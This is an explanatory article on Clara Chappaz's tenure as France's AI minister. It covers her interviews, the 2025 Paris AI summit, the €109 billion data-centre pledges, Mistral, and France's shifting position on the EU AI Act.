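# Clara Chappaz's French broadcast interviews on artificial intelligence, 2024–2025

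## Who was Clara Chappaz, and which interviews did she give?

Clara Chappaz is a French official and former start-up executive. From September 2024 to October 2025, she held the first French government post with artificial intelligence in its title. Euronews reported her appointment under the headline *France appoints first AI minister amid political unrest* (Davies, 2024). The Paris AI Action Summit took place during her term, on 10 and 11 February 2025. She argued in Parliament, in the press and on air that France and Europe should build their own AI industry, on terms different from those of the United States and China.

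Chappaz was secretary of state, the most junior rank in a French government, from 21 September to 23 December 2024. She was then minister delegate, meaning a minister attached to a senior minister, until 5 October 2025. She was promoted when François Bayrou's government replaced Michel Barnier's. The dates come from *Délibération n° 2025-388 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025), an opinion by the HATVP, the authority that checks former ministers' new jobs for conflicts of interest.

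A decree of 10 December 2025 made Chappaz France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI. Adrien Abecassis, a career diplomat, succeeded her on 24 August 2026, according to Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026). Perreau's *Clara Chappaz* (2026), in the business daily *Les Echos*, had already reported that she was going to work for President Emmanuel Macron as an adviser. Her brief covers France's attractiveness to investors, digital policy and AI. FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026) also lists the protection of minors from online platforms.

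Her background was in business. According to the OECD's speaker biography, *Clara Chappaz*, she studied at the business school Essec, worked for e-commerce start-ups in Asia, took an MBA at Harvard, and was then sales director at Vestiaire Collective, a Paris platform for second-hand luxury goods. In November 2021 she took over the French Tech mission, the public office that supports French start-ups, and she ran it for almost three years until she joined the government as a minister. Her declaration of interests to the HATVP lists the economy ministry as her employer for those years.

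### What her office could decide

For its first three months, the office sat under the minister for higher education and research, at the bottom of the government's order of protocol. Latombe, an MP from the Vendée, objected to this in a written question published on 8 October 2024, *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*. Earlier governments had put digital affairs under the economy ministry, which many experts already found too narrow, and they wanted a full ministry. Latombe thought that putting the office under the research ministry drastically narrowed the job again. He also disliked the title, because AI is one part of digital technology and naming it first suggested to him that cybersecurity and digital sovereignty would be lower priorities.

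Latombe had asked what resources Chappaz would have to handle so many responsibilities at once. The government published its reply five months later, on 11 March 2025, and specified no budget or staff. By then Chappaz had moved to the economy ministry, which had also employed her at French Tech. In its reply, the government presented the move as a way to join digital policy to economic policy.

AI was a smaller part of Chappaz's remit than her title implied. She was to support French and European digital companies against large foreign competitors, and to help businesses and public services adopt digital tools. She was also to see that France properly applied the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant platforms, the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content and other risks, and NIS2, a cybersecurity directive. These are all European laws. Her remit also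 covered cyberbullying, a French law on online safety, and access to digital services for people who struggle with them. On AI, she was to steer the implementation ("la mise en œuvre") of policies for ethical, sovereign and competitive AI, in line with the national strategy and the European Union's 2024 AI Act.

"Carrying out" is the important part. Other people made most of the large decisions:

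- Macron launched the national AI strategy in 2018, and it was he who announced the €109 billion of mostly private AI investment on the eve of the summit.
- The summit itself belonged to Anne Bouverot, whom the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* lists as the president's special envoy for organising it.
- The prime minister signed the opening pages of the French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a paper that gave the national strategy a "new impulse" in computing sites, talent and public services.
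- The economy minister was Chappaz's superior from December 2024.
- In Brussels, the EU institutions had already written the AI Act, and the European Commission enforces its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Mistral's Le Chat.

She did have projects of her own. On 15 October 2024 she presented a bill to the cabinet on cybersecurity and the resilience of critical infrastructure. On 1 July 2025 the government launched "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), a plan to spread AI through French businesses. In his preface to the French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l’IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025), the prime minister credits her with leading it.

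Timing limited her too. The decree that defined her powers as secretary of state dates from 7 November 2024, almost seven weeks after her appointment. The decree for her second post dates from 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit opened. These limits affect how to read her interviews. She was describing her own work when she discussed start-ups, business adoption or the cybersecurity bill, but mostly defending other people's decisions when she discussed the investment total or the content of European law. She could argue for a change in French policy but could not order one.

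### The Paris summit

The Paris meeting was the third in a series. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and focused it on the severe risks that the most advanced models might pose. South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024, adding innovation and inclusion to the agenda and dropping "safety" from the title, which became the AI Seoul Summit. France, with India as co-chair, put "action" in the title and widened the programme to five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. AFNU's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’IA* (2025), a handbook from the French United Nations association, covers these themes and includes figures on AI's environmental impact. AI safety, in the sense of work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, came mainly under trust. The official presentation,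 the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), described what AI could do for health, education and labour before turning to the difficulties. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) counts participants from more than 100 countries.

Chappaz defended the summit more than she shaped it. The foreign affairs committee of the National Assembly, the lower house of Parliament, heard Bouverot before it heard her. At her hearing on 18 March 2025, according to the Assembly's record, Chappaz called the summit "un immense succès" and a moment of collective pride.

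### The AFP interview and the "third way"

Chappaz first set out a programme in autumn 2024, while still secretary of state, in an interview with Agence France-Presse (AFP), a news agency rather than a broadcaster. Tom Travel, a travel industry trade site, quotes the central passage, in which she said she wanted to make France "une grande puissance de l'IA" (a great AI power). Her reasons were economic sovereignty, attractiveness, competitiveness and "un enjeu existentiel pour porter notre vision du monde" (an existential matter of carrying France's view of the world). On her LinkedIn profile, she listed four main objectives to go with this aim.

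The "existential" danger Chappaz described was that France would have no say in a technology that other countries build and fill with their own assumptions. In debates on AI safety, the word usually refers to the possibility that AI could end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. Chappaz's concern is a reason to build more AI in France, and quickly, while someone worried about the risk to humanity might well want to slow down. A government can share both concerns, but it would have to choose which to put its effort into, because they call for different policies.

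Chappaz called the French and European alternative a "third way", an approach to AI distinct from those of the United States and China. The phrase has no confirmed programme or date, so it is safer to treat it as a label for her position than as a quotation from an interview. The March 2025 reply to Latombe, with its "ethical, sovereign and competitive" AI, comes closest to defining it. Those three aims can conflict, and the slogan does not specify which takes priority. A French company may become more competitive but less sovereign by renting American computing power, and a rule that makes AI more ethical may cost a small firm more than a large one.

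She also saw AI as a matter for politicians and not just engineers. French Tech Journal's *France's AI Ambitions* quotes her as calling it "eminently political". The occasion of the remark is unconfirmed, so it should not be treated as something she said on air.

### The broadcast record

Only one of Chappaz's broadcast exchanges can be traced, through a quotation in a press article. The station, programme and interviewer are unconfirmed. French ministers' interviews can also be preserved as transcripts on vie-publique.fr, the government's site for public statements, or as recordings in broadcasters' archives. A minister with her responsibilities would ordinarily have gone on air far more often than once in a year, so the single account reflects thin documentation and is a poor guide to how often she spoke.

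The exchange apparently dates from January 2025. Gavin Mortimer, writing in the British weekly *The Spectator*, places it a few days after Macron's 6 January speech warning France's ambassadors about Elon Musk. Chappaz was worried about the direction of certain social media platforms and their effect on the millions of French people who use them. She said that "wrong opinions" had to come off them, though she had meant to say "wrong information", and the presenter interrupted to ask what a wrong opinion was.

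Mortimer is a hostile source. His article accuses French progressives of supporting free speech only for people they agree with, and the embarrassment he describes on her face is his own observation. But he accepts that she misspoke, which makes the correction more believable than if it had come from her staff. The slip still matters because even the corrected version goes further than the law she was responsible for applying. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on illegal content when someone reports it, and requires the largest ones to assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to public debate. It does not require them to delete every false statement. The European Commission is the main supervisor of the largest platforms, so a French minister could press for action against them but could not take it herself.

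One exchange is not enough to tell how much of her airtime went to AI, but it does show that an interview with the minister for AI could be about something else. Other subjects came up in Parliament too. While she was minister delegate, she told an MP, in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, that she wanted to ban social networks for children under 15. She first listed disorders that she linked to their use, including anxiety, attention problems and the promotion of extreme thinness. She presented the ban as a continuation of work by Laurent Marcangeli, the politician behind a 2023 French law on the same age limit. At the March hearing on the summit, a committee member wanted to hear from her about foreign interference through digital technology.

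Even when broadcasters covered AI heavily, they did not always ask Chappaz to explain it. France Inter, the main public radio station, planned to devote much of its schedule to AI on 10 February 2025, the summit's first day. Radio France's press release *IA : il faut qu’on s’parle !* (2025), published four days earlier, lists neither Chappaz nor any other minister among the guests. Nicolas Demorand and Léa Salamé were to conduct the main morning interview with Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Xavier Niel, the founder of the telecoms group Iliad. In the evening, Fabienne Sintes was to broadcast live from the summit, with a long interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic. Most of the other guests were doctors, philosophers and environmental researchers. The press release covers only one station's plans for one day, and the actual broadcasts may have differed.

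A proper count of her public radio appearances should be possible. Radio France's *Baromètre du pluralisme* (2026) is a monthly list of every guest on the group's news programmes, with the date, the programme, the capacity in which the person spoke and the themes. The February 2026 edition, which covers a month after Chappaz had left the government, lists 1,752 different guests across three stations. Similar lists for September 2024 to October 2025 would date her public radio interviews and sort them roughly by subject. They would not show how long she spoke, and they would leave out all television and private radio stations such as RTL, Europe 1 and Sud Radio.

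## What did she say about investment, data centres and Mistral?

Chappaz argued that AI would determine which countries held economic power, that France was well placed to compete, and that the country should therefore attract capital and build computing capacity at home. She made parts of this case during the week of the Paris summit in two video clips for AFP, which sells footage to television stations.

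On 10 February 2025, the summit's first day, she spoke of France's "considerable advantages" in developing AI. According to the description of AFP's clip *AI summit*, she also called the contest with the United States and China "a race of values, a race of civilisational models", in which France was looking for partners. Four days earlier, after a meeting of ministers on AI, she had announced that 35 French sites were "ready-to-use" for AI data centres, according to the footage library Kurator.

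Chappaz told AFP in autumn 2024 that she did not want to compete head-on with the Americans. Tom Travel reports that she wanted a "troisième voie" (third way) with "éthique, frugalité et inclusivité" (ethics, frugality and inclusiveness). Around the time of the summit, she defined it differently, as a path "between purely market-based vision and overly coercive approaches". O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand quote this definition in *La Machine #17*, a newsletter on French AI, from an interview whose outlet they do not name. It leaves out frugality, which would have been hard to reconcile with the summit's main economic news, a very large programme of data centres.

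Macron (2025) described the advantages in more detail in a speech at the end of the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*. He said that France trained 40,000 data and AI specialists a year and would raise that to 100,000. He also said that nuclear plants produced more than 75% of France's electricity and that the country had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. He told investors they would not have to drill for oil or gas, only "plug, baby, plug".

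### The €109 billion

Macron announced the total on the television channel France 2 on 9 February 2025, to be spent "in the coming years". Most of it was for data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés* (Piquard, 2025), an article in *Le Monde*, lists the main pledges made public by then, and O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand add some details.

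| Investor | Pledge | Date given | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, with French partners | €30–50 billion | None | A data centre campus of up to 1 gigawatt |
| Brookfield, a Canadian fund | €20 billion | By 2030 | A very large data centre at Cambrai, in the north |
| Bpifrance, the French state investment bank | €10 billion | By 2029 | AI companies and business adoption |
| Iliad, a French telecoms group | €3 billion | None | Data centres (€2.5 billion), research and applications |
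| Mistral | "Several billion" | Opening "in the coming months" | Its own data centre in Essonne, south of Paris |

Without Mistral, these pledges add up to between €63 billion and €83 billion. The remaining €26–46 billion had to come from Mistral and other companies. Macron mentioned Orange and Thales, two large French groups, but Piquard gives no amounts for them. The Emirates and Brookfield account for 46% to 64% of the €109 billion total.

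Very little of this was public money. Macron described the €109 billion as private investment, foreign and French. Bpifrance is largely state-owned, so either its €10 billion is not part of the total or his description is slightly wrong. For comparison, the government put its own spending on AI research and technology since 2018 at just over €2.5 billion in the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025).

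Chappaz was less careful than Macron to distinguish private investment from public money. Answering a question in the National Assembly just after the summit, she said that "we" had announced €109 billion of investment to speed up the deployment of AI in France. She did not mention that the money was mostly private, so a listener could easily have taken it for a government budget.

Critics disliked the emphasis on money. The newsletter cafetech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* ("Billions for AI... and nothing else"), compared the summit to a vast promotional campaign for France, although its official purpose was international action on AI in the public interest. A practical objection was that a pledge becomes an investment only when the developer has land, a grid connection, permits and customers, and can fall through before then.

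The 35 sites were the government's attempt to deal with the first two. They covered about 1,200 hectares, an average of 34 hectares each. The government had identified them with local authorities before the summit. "Ready-to-use" meant that a developer could expect suitable land and power, but not necessarily a building.

### How the total compares with Stargate

OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, an American data centre project, in January 2025 with President Trump's backing. Its planned cost was $500 billion, or about €485 billion. Macron called the French total "the equivalent for France" of Stargate.

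The figures support his claim. France has about 68 million people and the United States about 340 million, so the French pledges came to roughly €1,600 per person and Stargate to roughly €1,400. The French pledges equalled about 3.7% of France's annual GDP, while Stargate equalled about 1.7% of US GDP.

However, the two totals measure different things. Stargate was a single project, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were all building data centres outside it. The French figure combined pledges from many companies across France. A fair comparison would set it against everything that companies planned to spend on AI in the United States. Some of the French total also came from a Stargate investor, MGX, which was a leading partner in the Emirati campus in France.

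Relative size may be the wrong test anyway, because a company training a very large model needs the same amount of computing power whatever the size of its home country. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French think tank, set a minimum target for France of a tenth of American AI computing power, in line with the relative size of the two economies. That meant 5 to 6 gigawatts by 2028. It estimated that a more ambitious target of 20 gigawatts by 2030 would cost €250–300 billion, more than twice what Macron had announced.

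### Electricity

Interviewers asked Macron about the environmental impact of data centres. He replied that French data centres would be clean because they ran on nuclear power, and that they would not take electricity from households because France was already exporting a surplus.

The exported 90 terawatt-hours would run about 10 gigawatts of data centres for a year, since each gigawatt uses 8.8 terawatt-hours a year at constant full power. That is comfortably enough for the early projects, but by January 2026 developers were seeking 28.6 gigawatts, which would use about 250 terawatt-hours a year at full power. Many of those data centres may never be built, and data centres rarely draw their maximum all the time, but the surplus is limited and other users want it too. The Shift Project, a French energy and climate group, warned that data centres could compete for power with electric transport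 and new factories.

National totals also don't show local problems. Ifri (2025), a study from the French Institute of International Relations, puts data centres at 1% to 1.3% of the world's electricity use and AI at less than 0.2%. These shares are small, but data centres cluster together, and Piquard reports that they had already led to disputes about grid capacity around Paris and in Marseille. Marseille had considered a moratorium on new data centres, according to Piquard.

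A more recent case is Gauriaguet, north of Bordeaux, where a developer plans a 400-megawatt site. The association Data for Good estimates that it would need as much electricity as 730,000 households and as much water as 209,000 people. *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance du Sud-Ouest* (Loupia, 2026) reported these figures in December 2026. The electricity estimate is best read as an upper limit, since it equals about 4,800 kilowatt-hours per household if the site runs at full power all year.

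### Sovereignty with foreign money

The most awkward objection for Chappaz was about sovereignty, because foreign funds were paying for much of the infrastructure meant to make France independent. Latombe, the MP who had earlier questioned the scope of her office, welcomed the new data centres but asked whose data they would hold and how the government would protect it. He also wanted public bodies to buy from French and European suppliers.

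In the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, published on 13 February 2025, Chappaz called data sovereignty "absolument cruciale". She relied mainly on SecNumCloud, a French security certification for cloud services that helps ensure the most sensitive data gets the right level of protection. She said the state was also funding work to help French providers such as OVHcloud and Scaleway reach that standard, and that France would keep pushing for a European equivalent.

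This was a reasonable answer about sensitive data, but Latombe had also asked about the new data centres. Chappaz set no conditions on who could own them or what they could store, and she did not address his point about public purchasing. The exchange ended with Latombe asking her to move the national health data platform, which Microsoft hosted at the time, to a sovereign provider.

Other members of the government saw no contradiction. Marc Ferracci, the industry minister, stood in for Chappaz in the Assembly while she was at the summit. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he said the €109 billion would create jobs and build French sovereignty. The sovereignty claim has some merit, because a data centre on French soil is subject to French law, and the government can inspect it or, in an emergency, take control of it. But France gains much less influence over the chips, which come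 mostly from the American company Nvidia, or over the models that customers choose to run.

### Mistral, Le Chat and DeepSeek

Chappaz did not mention Mistral in her traceable statements from the week of the summit, although it was the obvious example of what France could do. Both companies she named to Latombe were cloud providers. Macron and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, made the case for Mistral in public.

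Mistral released a mobile app for Le Chat, its assistant, on 6 February 2025, the day of the ministers' meeting on AI. Loeve (2025), in *French startup Mistral rolls out app in escalating AI race*, discussed the launch alongside the success of DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company that had shaken stock markets in January with a model that rivalled the leading American ones and cost much less to use. Iliad's mobile operator, Free, offered its subscribers the paid version of Le Chat at no charge. Macron announced that Peugeot and Citroën had finalised an agreement with Mistral, and urged European companies to "buy European".

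Le Chat drew praise especially for its speed. Cerebras, an American chipmaker, said it had helped Mistral reach that speed, so even this French success relied partly on American hardware.

Mensch thought that talent and efficiency mattered more than size. He told *Le Parisien* that Mistral had brought some 60 scientists back from the United States and had shown that a company did not need €100 billion straight away to build the best models. Mistral called DeepSeek's R1 model "a great and complementary piece of open-source technology" in AFP's *France's Mistral hails DeepSeek's AI model* (2025). If DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, could catch up with the Americans cheaply, perhaps a small French company like Mistral could too.

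In a March paper on DeepSeek, however, Ifri (2025) described R1 as an optimisation of existing techniques and rejected the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. On this reading, DeepSeek showed that a skilled follower could cut costs but left open whether it could also take the lead.

DeepSeek's example also weakened part of the French case, because if good models were becoming cheap to build, France had less reason to want €109 billion of data centres. The best reply is that cheaper models attract more users, and every answer takes computing power to produce. That argument supports data centres that run models more strongly than the enormous sites that companies use to train them.

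It also depends on French businesses using AI, which was the purpose of "Osez l'IA", the adoption plan Chappaz led from July 2025. The plan's preface gives the French government's figures of more than 1,000 young AI companies in France and €2.7 billion of investment in French AI in 2024. More adoption would give those companies more customers only if businesses chose French products.

### The position by late 2026

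The government's fullest account of progress dates from 30 January 2026, after Chappaz had left. Her successor as minister, Anne Le Hénanff, brought the developers together and published the results in *Rencontres des Centres de données* (Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, 2026). The number of suitable sites had risen from 35 to 63, and 26 of them had a developer. More than three quarters of the 13 developers that had made announcements at the summit or later investment events had a site or were securing one.

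Le Hénanff said that the promises were turning into concrete progress, but most of that progress was still at the planning stage. Only about a fifth of the capacity that developers wanted, 5.8 of 28.6 gigawatts, had both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid. That is close to the think tank's minimum target of 5 to 6 gigawatts by 2028, but the target was for working capacity. The government expected even its five "fast track" sites to wait three to four years for their connections, until 2029 or 2030.

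One of the five is Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris where a €50 billion "AI Campus" is planned. Its backers are MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026. It appears to be the campus that the Emirates promised before the summit. The mix of backers makes the original €109 billion harder to interpret, because if Bpifrance and Mistral are paying for their shares out of their own pledges, adding up the pledges would count that money twice. The regional environmental authority called the project's scale "extraordinary", and residents were still attending information meetings about it that summer.

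Some developers saved time by buying existing buildings. The founder of DataOne told an Assemblée nationale inquiry into France's digital dependence that in 2024 his company had bought two older sites in Isère, in the south-east, to turn into what he called AI factories.

Mistral has grown quickly. In 2025 Sophia Chikirou, a left-wing MP, was worried enough about reports of a possible takeover by Apple to ask the government to protect it. Her *Préserver Mistral AI* described it as the only leading European company in generative AI. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced in September 2026 that the company had raised a further €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Mistral will have to compete with much richer American companies to reach the goal in that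 title. It has stayed independent of Apple, but it relies on money from outside Europe. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Samsung, the South Korean electronics company, led the round and that a European Commission fund co-led it.

The danger of relying on American AI was mostly hypothetical until June 2026, when the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic's top models. This made the sovereignty argument much more urgent. On 17 June, Erwan Balanant, an MP from Latombe's party, told the Assembly that "la décision du président Trump" obliged France to think about an AI that respected its democratic principles. He did not specify which decision, but the date and subject fit the suspension. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, replied by calling for investment in AI companies, data centres and electricity, according to the Assemblée nationale's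 *Intelligence artificielle* for that day. He wanted AI with its whole production chain in France and Europe.

Chappaz had been making a similar case since 2024. In a written interview after the 2026 New Delhi summit, the successor to the Paris one, she described a struggle between the rest of the world and a few states and companies that "hold the keys to this technology" (Fondation France-Asie, *Interview Nouveaux Regards with Clara Chappaz*).

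The suspension strengthened the case for Mistral more than the case for the €109 billion. A French company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever Washington decides. A data centre doesn't provide that protection if its customers depend on an American model, and its owner will still need American chips when the current ones wear out. Mensch was blunter about this than Lescure. He told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that Europe had to compete in AI, then asked whether it could do so without depending on foreign suppliers and answered "évidemment non" (obviously not). He hoped instead that Europe could strengthen its position with those suppliers and sell more of its own technology.

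## What did she say about AI risks and the EU AI Act?

Chappaz defended the EU AI Act as long as it did not slow down European companies. When she talked about danger, she usually meant what hostile people might do with AI, such as faking a video or attacking a hospital. Her longest statements on both subjects came in testimony to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 18 March 2025 and its defence committee on 26 March, not in broadcast interviews.

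### What the Act requires

The Act bans a few uses of AI, including systems that score people on their social behaviour and most emotion recognition at work or school. These bans took effect on 2 February 2025, about a week before the summit. The Act allows uses it calls "high-risk", such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan, but suppliers must test and document their systems and allow for human oversight. Most everyday uses face light requirements or none.

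A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, regardless of how people use them. Developers must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble gives examples of such risks, including help with biological weapons and models that escape human control.

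The 1-gigawatt campus planned with the Emirates could hold several hundred thousand such chips, enough to pass the threshold in less than a day. The investment Chappaz promoted could therefore help France produce models subject to the Act's strictest requirements.

### France's attempt to lighten the rules

In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk came from how people used a model, and that strict rules would hurt young European companies before they could catch up. Mistral, then less than a year old, lobbied for lighter rules, and its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Opponents replied that a small company building on someone else's model cannot fix a fault inside it, so the duties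 had to start with the model's developer. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the final text included them, with exemptions for many open-source models. France accepted that text in February 2024.

According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), the left-wing MP Arnaud Le Gall told Chappaz at the first hearing that Europe had weakened its requirements partly to satisfy Mistral, and asked whether people did not also need protection. Chappaz replied that France had always wanted to regulate AI through its uses and that the EU AI Act did this. She did not discuss Mistral's lobbying, but she defended the company's partnership with Microsoft, saying that French models needed distributors.

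Her reply is closer to what France wanted in 2023 than to what the law contains. The bans and the high-risk rules mostly depend on how AI is used, but the 10^25 threshold applies to a model before anyone uses it.

### Regulation, innovation and trust

Speaking about online safety in general, Chappaz said in late 2024 that regulation "n'est pas une fin en soi" (is not an end in itself). Tom Travel reports that she saw regulation as a tool to protect citizens and their freedoms without holding back innovation.

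On 18 March, she applied the same reasoning to the AI Act, calling it a tool for competitiveness that could guarantee fair competition but warning that it must not hold back innovation in practice. She promised to apply it in France in a balanced way that favoured innovation. She said Europe could not be content with consuming or regulating AI and had to design it too.

Rules can arguably help companies compete. One European law is easier to follow than 27 national ones, and a hospital may buy more readily from a supplier that meets a recognised standard. But paperwork that would barely affect Google's budget can take up a large part of a start-up's. Chappaz welcomed the EU's promise to simplify its rules, but she did not tell the committee which duties she wanted to cut.

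She sounded prouder of the law eight days later, after an MP asked about AI-generated images. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2025), she responded to the complaint that Europe regulates while others innovate by saying that Europeans could be proud of having rejected certain practices. The two statements are compatible, and the difference in tone probably came more from the question than from a change of mind.

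"Trustworthy AI" (*IA de confiance*) had two meanings in Chappaz's testimony. She presented it to the defence committee as a field of research that the state had funded. When she described the "cafés IA", public discussions meant to reach two million people, she wanted to create enough trust for everyone to feel entitled to try the technology. A system can become more popular without becoming more reliable, so greater public trust would be little evidence of reliability.

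Chappaz also wrote an essay on AI and political reason for *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a special issue from Horizons, the centre-right party of former prime minister Édouard Philippe. Its editorial quotes the writer Giuliano da Empoli, who compares Western politicians facing the technology companies to the Aztecs facing the conquistadors.

### The call for a pause

In July 2025, the heads of 46 large companies, including Airbus and Mistral, wrote to the EU asking for a two-year pause of the Act, as AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported. ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* names Arthur Mensch among the signatories and traces the letter to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group launched alongside the Paris summit.

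The request put Chappaz in an awkward position because it came from the companies she most wanted to help and concerned a law she had promised to apply. There is no traceable public response from her. The Commission refused the next day. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier ruling out any pause or grace period. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned, and Mistral signed the voluntary code that explains how to meet them.

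France openly backed a delay six weeks after Chappaz left the government. On 18 November 2025, her successor, Anne Le Hénanff, told a conference in Berlin that France and Germany supported delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by one year (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). The argument was that companies and regulators needed more time (CADE, *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*). The Commission proposed its own amendments the following day.

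By January 2026, France wanted deeper reforms to the AI Act as well as a delay. Bertuzzi (2026), in *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes*, reported that it was looking for allies to pass the urgent postponement separately, leaving time to negotiate the reforms. Other countries were sceptical.

The main practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which tell companies how to show that their systems comply, were late. The Sénat, the upper house of the French Parliament, describes a rushed negotiation to change the law before the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). It became law as *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026. The table compares the new dates with the original timetable, as summarised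 in the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025).

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

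Stand-alone systems got a 16-month delay, more than France and Germany had asked for but less than the companies wanted. The rules for general-purpose models, which France had fought in 2023, were not delayed.

From late 2024 to autumn 2025, Chappaz's public position was that Europe should keep the AI Act and apply it gently. It is hard to show that she changed her mind during that time. The clear move towards postponement came under Le Hénanff.

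### The risks she named

Disinformation came up at both hearings. Chappaz told the foreign affairs committee that AI made it possible to produce misleading content on a new scale, and gave the example of a fake video from March 2022 in which President Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms. But she also cited ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, which had found that hostile groups do not necessarily need AI to interfere in another country's affairs. Her remedies included media education, AI tools that detect fakes, and Viginum, the state service that tracks foreign interference online.

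She was also more careful about free speech than she had been in the January exchange over "wrong opinions". She told the defence committee that neither the Commission nor a national government could decide whether a piece of content was true.

Chappaz overstated the AI Act's restrictions on faked images. When Valérie Bazin-Malgras, a conservative MP, asked how the government would control them, Chappaz said that the Act banned the use of images to manipulate information. The Act bans AI manipulation only where a system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. For most deepfakes, it requires disclosure that they are artificial, a duty Chappaz also mentioned.

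On cyberattacks, she said ANSSI had recorded nearly 12 incidents a day in 2024, 15% more than the year before. She had just visited a hospital in Bourg-en-Bresse where an attack had destroyed 52 servers. The staff coped well because they had helped a neighbouring hospital through an earlier attack and had prepared photographs of the cables to unplug. Her cybersecurity bill would extend security duties from about 500 organisations to 15,000. She also warned about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the data used to train a model, and had invited companies to propose defences.

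On jobs, Chappaz worried about a gap between people who use AI and people who don't. She said that thirteen million people in France already struggled with digital tools, and that in one hospital the youngest doctors planned their shifts with AI while some colleagues never used it. She wanted more training, including AI lessons in two school grades from autumn 2025. Training helps people whose jobs change, but it helps less when an employer needs fewer people because AI can do the work.

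Copyright was a more immediate dispute, and Chappaz acknowledged that authors create "works and not data". She hoped that the training-data summaries required by the AI Act would let authors exercise their rights. These summaries may help authors discover that a developer used their work, but they don't get authors paid, so Chappaz and the culture minister, Rachida Dati, promised talks between the AI and cultural industries. The talks opened on 2 June 2025 with a speech by Chappaz. In *Discours de Clara Chappaz* (2025), she called AI the kind of technological change that comes once in a century.

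She accepted that AI uses a lot of energy. She pointed to nuclear power and to the Coalition for Sustainable AI, a summit initiative to encourage smaller models and more efficient data centres.

At the defence hearing, Chappaz mentioned that algorithms can be opaque, but she did not discuss bias (AI decisions that treat some groups unfairly) or the possibility that humans could lose control of an advanced AI system. No journalist asked her about loss of control or AI-assisted biological weapons in any traceable broadcast interview.

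MPs on the defence committee asked the closest questions. Frank Giletti, of the far-right National Rally, asked whether increasingly autonomous weapons could weaken human control over nuclear deterrence. Chappaz said it was not for her to comment and that she would pass his questions to the armed forces minister, which was a fair answer given her job. Marie Récalde, a Socialist, asked whether France was allowing itself to develop lethal autonomous weapons on the grounds that a human would always be involved. Chappaz replied that the AI Act gave each country a framework for setting its own policy. This was a poor answer, because the Act does not apply to systems built only for military use.

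She generally held that technology is neither good nor bad and that only its uses are. This view fits a faked video or an attack on a hospital, where someone intends harm, but it fits poorly with loss of control, where a model could do serious damage even though nobody has misused it. Someone who accepts this danger has a reason to test the model itself before release, and to hold it back if the tests go badly.

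### INESIA

France created a body that could run such tests, INESIA, which the government announced on 31 January 2025. It brings together four existing organisations: ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of government data experts who study digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's business directorate steer it.

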